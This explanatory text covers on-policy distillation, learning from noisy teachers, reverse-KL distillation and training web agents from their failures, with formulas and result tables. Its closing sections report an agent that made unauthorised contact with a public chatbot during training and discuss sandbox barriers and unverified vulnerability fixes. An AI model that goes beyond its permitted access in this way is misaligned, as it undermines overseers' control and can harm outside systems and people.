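On-policy distillation trains the model on text that it wrote itself. A teacher, usually a larger or better-trained model, takes the place of the human expert. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues described the method for language models in 2024. In a common version, one round goes as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher processes the same prompt and answer. For each token the student wrote, it computes the probability that it would have given that token at that point.
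3. The training program compares the teacher's probability with the student's own.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to make tokens that the teacher considers unlikely less probable. The student then writes new answers.

With x for the prompt, y_t for the token at position t and y_{<t} for the text before it, the quantity to minimise is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

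averaged over the student's own answers. Suppose the student writes "7" with a probability of 0.5. If the teacher's probability is 0.01, the term is 3.9 and training makes "7" less likely at that point. If the teacher's probability is 0.9, the term is −0.59 and training makes it more likely.

This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the forward version, the teacher instead proposes a token at each position in the student's text, and the student learns to predict it. The proposed token is only a label and never enters the text. This is much like DAgger with the learner always choosing the actions.

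The unfinished policy therefore acts from the first round. This would be reckless on the road beside the drop, but here its actions only add tokens to a file that the engineer can delete. They could do harm if the answers went to real users or if a program ran the code in them.

Otherwise, the main drawback of letting the student write is computing time. In Sriraman and colleagues' experiment on school mathematics, each on-policy run took about 24 hours and each cloning run about three, though they attribute most of the difference to their hardware and a simple implementation. The engineer can choose whichever method produces the better model for the money.

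### Teachers that make mistakes

Sriraman and colleagues ask which method is better when the teacher is unreliable. They assume a clean expert π* whose behaviour the learner should match, but the learner has access only to a noisy version:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu(a\mid s)$$

At each step, the noisy expert follows the clean one with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution ν. An accurate copy of the noisy expert would reproduce its mistakes, so copying is no longer enough.

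A mistake in a recording affects more than one label because the noisy expert continues from it, so the rest of the text may be weak evidence of what the clean expert would have written. The table shows how quickly this becomes a problem for a teacher that errs at one token in 100. The last column gives the factor (1 − η)^−(T+2), by which noise multiplies the number of recordings in the bound for cloning.

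| Tokens in an answer | Recordings without a mistake | Factor for cloning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 2.8 |
| 300 | 5% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 24,000 |

Sriraman and colleagues prove that no offline method can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case, even if it knows η and ν exactly and the clean expert always chooses the same action in the same state. The growth matters only when the teacher is likely to err at least once per answer. If the teacher errs on one token in 10,000, the factor for a 1,000-token answer is only 1.1.

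If the learner writes the text and the noisy expert only labels it, a mistake affects only one label, because the next label is still for text the learner chose. When the clean expert always picks the same token, that token has probability at least 1 − η among the labels. Any wrong token has probability at most ηρ, where ρ is the highest probability that the noise gives to any one token. The right token is therefore the most probable label as long as η(1 + ρ) is below 1.

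For this case, they give an algorithm that requires an upper limit on η but not knowledge of ν. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to 1/(1 − η(1 + ρ))², with η set to that limit. This factor doesn't depend on the length of the answer, so for a teacher known to err on at most 1% of tokens, noise raises the number of rounds by at most about 4%, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. If the clean expert chooses at random between several good tokens, their main algorithm requires exact knowledge of the noise, and the number of rounds it needs can grow with the square of the answer's length.

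### Sums and school mathematics

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a small artificial task, adding 31 numbers and giving the remainder after division by 7. The model writes the running total after each number. They took a teacher that had learned to do this perfectly and corrupted it so that it had a 20% chance of writing a random digit at each step. After the first wrong digit, everything it wrote was random. Of the 3 million solutions used for training, about 8,800 (0.29%) were free of mistakes.

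Cloning and two standard versions of on-policy distillation learned nothing useful from these solutions. Two new versions, called NAIL, reached perfect accuracy. With an uncorrupted teacher, cloning learned fastest.

NAIL differs from the standard versions mainly in how the student writes during training. A standard student draws each token at random according to its probabilities, while a NAIL student always takes the most probable one. If a student gives the right digit a probability of 0.6 at every step, random drawing produces 31 right digits in a row about once in 7.5 million attempts, while taking the most probable digit produces them every time. This difference mattered a great deal because the teacher's labels also became random after the student made a mistake.

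That rule makes the task unusually harsh, since a real teacher can often give useful feedback on a flawed text. The rule applied even when the teacher was supposedly clean, which helps explain why one standard version stayed near chance there too. The comparison also omits the obvious remedy of checking the running totals and cloning only the correct solutions. However, 8,800 examples might not have been enough, since the original teacher needed about 160,000 to reach perfect accuracy.

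The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. To add noise, Sriraman and colleagues raised the teacher's temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random. The teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where its answers often degenerated into random characters. The student solved 9.09% before training.

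With the teacher at temperature 1, all the on-policy methods did much better than cloning, and the best reached about 40%. The student was a quarter of the teacher's size and may have been unable to represent it, in which case interaction should help regardless of noise. Noise is therefore probably not the reason for the gap. At temperature 4, cloning left the student worse than before training, and the standard on-policy methods also failed. According to the main text, only the reverse version of NAIL was effective under this noise, but the appendix reports that both versions improved on the untrained student.

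A student can learn from a teacher that solves no problems at high temperature, because raising the temperature doesn't change which token the teacher ranks highest at a given point. The teacher's own answers fail because its badly chosen tokens stay in the text and it has to continue from them. When the student writes the text, those tokens never enter it.

### When the teacher's own text is enough

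*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026), another theoretical paper, finds that an offline learner can do as well as one that writes its own text. This appears to contradict the result of Sriraman and colleagues, but the two are compatible because the goals differ. Liu and colleagues measure how far the student's texts diverge from the teacher's actual texts, including its mistakes, so a recorded mistake is correct information about the target. An engineer who is content with the teacher's behaviour can rely on this result, but one who wants the teacher's skill without its mistakes faces the problem that Sriraman and colleagues describe.

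Let L* be the reverse divergence of the best student in the policy class, K the number of candidate students and n the number of texts. If the teacher reveals its whole probability distribution at every position, both kinds of learner can reach, with probability 1 − δ, a divergence of order

$$B\left(L^*+\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

The constant B limits how much of a student's average divergence can come from rare texts on which the student differs enormously from the teacher. B may grow with the length of the text, so the formula does not show that length is harmless.

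The teacher often reveals only the probability of the token that was written, as in the four steps above. This can put an on-policy learner at a large disadvantage. If the teacher strongly prefers one token out of 50,000, a student that writes a different one learns that its choice was poor but not which token was right. A text written by the teacher shows the preferred token. In the worst case, the number of texts an on-policy learner needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible tokens, if there are enough candidate students and the teacher may give their tokens very low probabilities. The offline learner avoids this growth if no text is vastly more probable under a candidate student than under the teacher.

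Liu and colleagues also show that common on-policy training objectives can settle on the wrong student. For example, one candidate might solve nearly every problem by algebra, while another always uses geometry. The algebra student matches the teacher except when it has to continue a geometric solution, where its loss is 10. It starts a geometric solution only once in 10,000 answers, so its average loss on its own answers is 0.001. The geometry student has a loss of 5 on every answer. But if training starts with the geometry student, the training program compares both candidates on geometric solutions, where the algebra student has the higher loss, and keeps the geometry student.

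To fix this, Liu and colleagues give less weight to text that a candidate would rarely have written itself. The algebra student's loss of 10 then counts for at most 0.001. They also cap the loss from any single text. Their offline method needs this cap too, because the teacher's texts may include solutions that a good student would never begin. The on-policy algorithm keeps a separate weight for every candidate policy, which is impossible for a real network, and they leave practical versions and experiments to later work.

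### Teaching a web agent from its failures

A software agent is a language model connected to a program that carries out some of the model's output, such as clicks, commands or messages. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small agents to use websites, with GPT-5.5 as the teacher. The teacher supplied text but no token probabilities, so the four steps above were impossible.

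At each step, their agent writes its reasoning, a plan, the number of the current plan step, a note to its memory and one browser action. Only the action reaches the website, but the rest stays in the agent's history and guides later steps. If the teacher corrected only the action, as DAgger would, the faulty plan behind it would remain in the history.

The WebKD method starts by cloning the teacher's successful runs. The resulting student then attempts the training tasks itself. For each failed run, the teacher identifies the first wrong step and rewrites that step and every later one, basing each correction on the page the student was shown at that step. The teacher writes the corrections in the student's style, because the student assigns such low probability to the teacher's usual wording that training would otherwise mostly adjust phrasing. Training also gives more weight to the parts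 of the reasoning that make the corrected action more likely.

The table shows success rates on test tasks from the version of the websites used in training. The teacher's own rate was 70.9%.

| Student | Cloning, actions only | Cloning, full responses | Reinforcement learning | Teacher finishes the failed run | WebKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 9.7% | 29.8% | 30.4% | 25.6% | 41.1% |
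| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.3% | 25.2% | 26.5% | 25.0% | 34.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19.4% | 29.4% | 20.7% | 34.3% | 39.8% |

WebKD did best with every student, but training on the student's own states seems to explain only part of this. With the smaller Qwen model, corrections in the teacher's usual wording raised the success rate to 33.0%, about 3 percentage points above cloning full responses, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing the corrections in the student's style added another 8 points. On live websites, every method had a success rate below 8%.

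The student had to act to collect its failures. In one example task, it had to order juice, a cocktail mix and pesto from a shop and report the confirmation codes. Ishmam and Marino trained it on self-contained copies of websites, where a mistaken order costs nothing. On a real shop's site, any wrong click on "Buy Now" could have spent somebody's money. They report success rates but don't count harmful actions, so the study can't show how dangerous the same training would be on real websites.

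The cloning stage has a similar problem. The student takes no actions on the websites while it learns from the teacher's runs, but the teacher had to use the websites to produce those runs. The teacher failed about three in ten of the test tasks. Ishmam and Marino removed failed runs from the training data, but on a live site this would not have cancelled any orders placed during those runs. Premise 4 requires an expert that stays in acceptable states, and an engineer can't assume that a teacher model does so just because it is more capable than the student.

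### Agents with access to real systems

Executing an unfinished policy can also do harm when an agent's commands reach real systems. The agent may delete the only copy of a file or send an email that nobody can recall. The news agency IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that OpenAI stopped a training run in September 2026 after an agent made unauthorised contact with a public chatbot. The agent was acting while it trained, so this was not offline imitation. The incident illustrates the hazard of executing an unfinished policy, but it is not a comparison of training methods and does not show how safe a cloned agent would have been after deployment.

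OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Barring access protects differently from offline training because the model can still choose a bad action. The barrier should keep that action from reaching the internet, so safety depends on the barrier, which may have faults. The Straits Times also reported that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

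An engineer could also have an unfinished agent propose actions without executing them. The agent would receive a page from one of the teacher's recorded runs and write its reasoning, plan and proposed click. The teacher would correct these, and the agent would then receive the next recorded page, whatever click it had proposed. The agent would learn from its own mistakes in reasoning at no risk to the website. But it would never see the pages its wrong clicks lead to, so there would still be a distribution shift between the pages it trains on and the pages it reaches in use.

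To include those pages, the engineer needs a copy of the website or a person who approves each action. Approving every action in 10,000 practice runs of 30 actions each, at five seconds per decision, takes more than 400 hours. Requiring approval only for purchases, messages and deletions would save much of that time, but an action that merely opens a connection can also be unauthorised, as in the OpenAI incident.

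Cloning avoids these difficulties during training, but the cloned agent must eventually use the tools. The smaller Qwen model, cloned from full responses, failed about seven in ten test tasks. If an engineer had connected it directly to a customer's accounts, those failures would have happened there.
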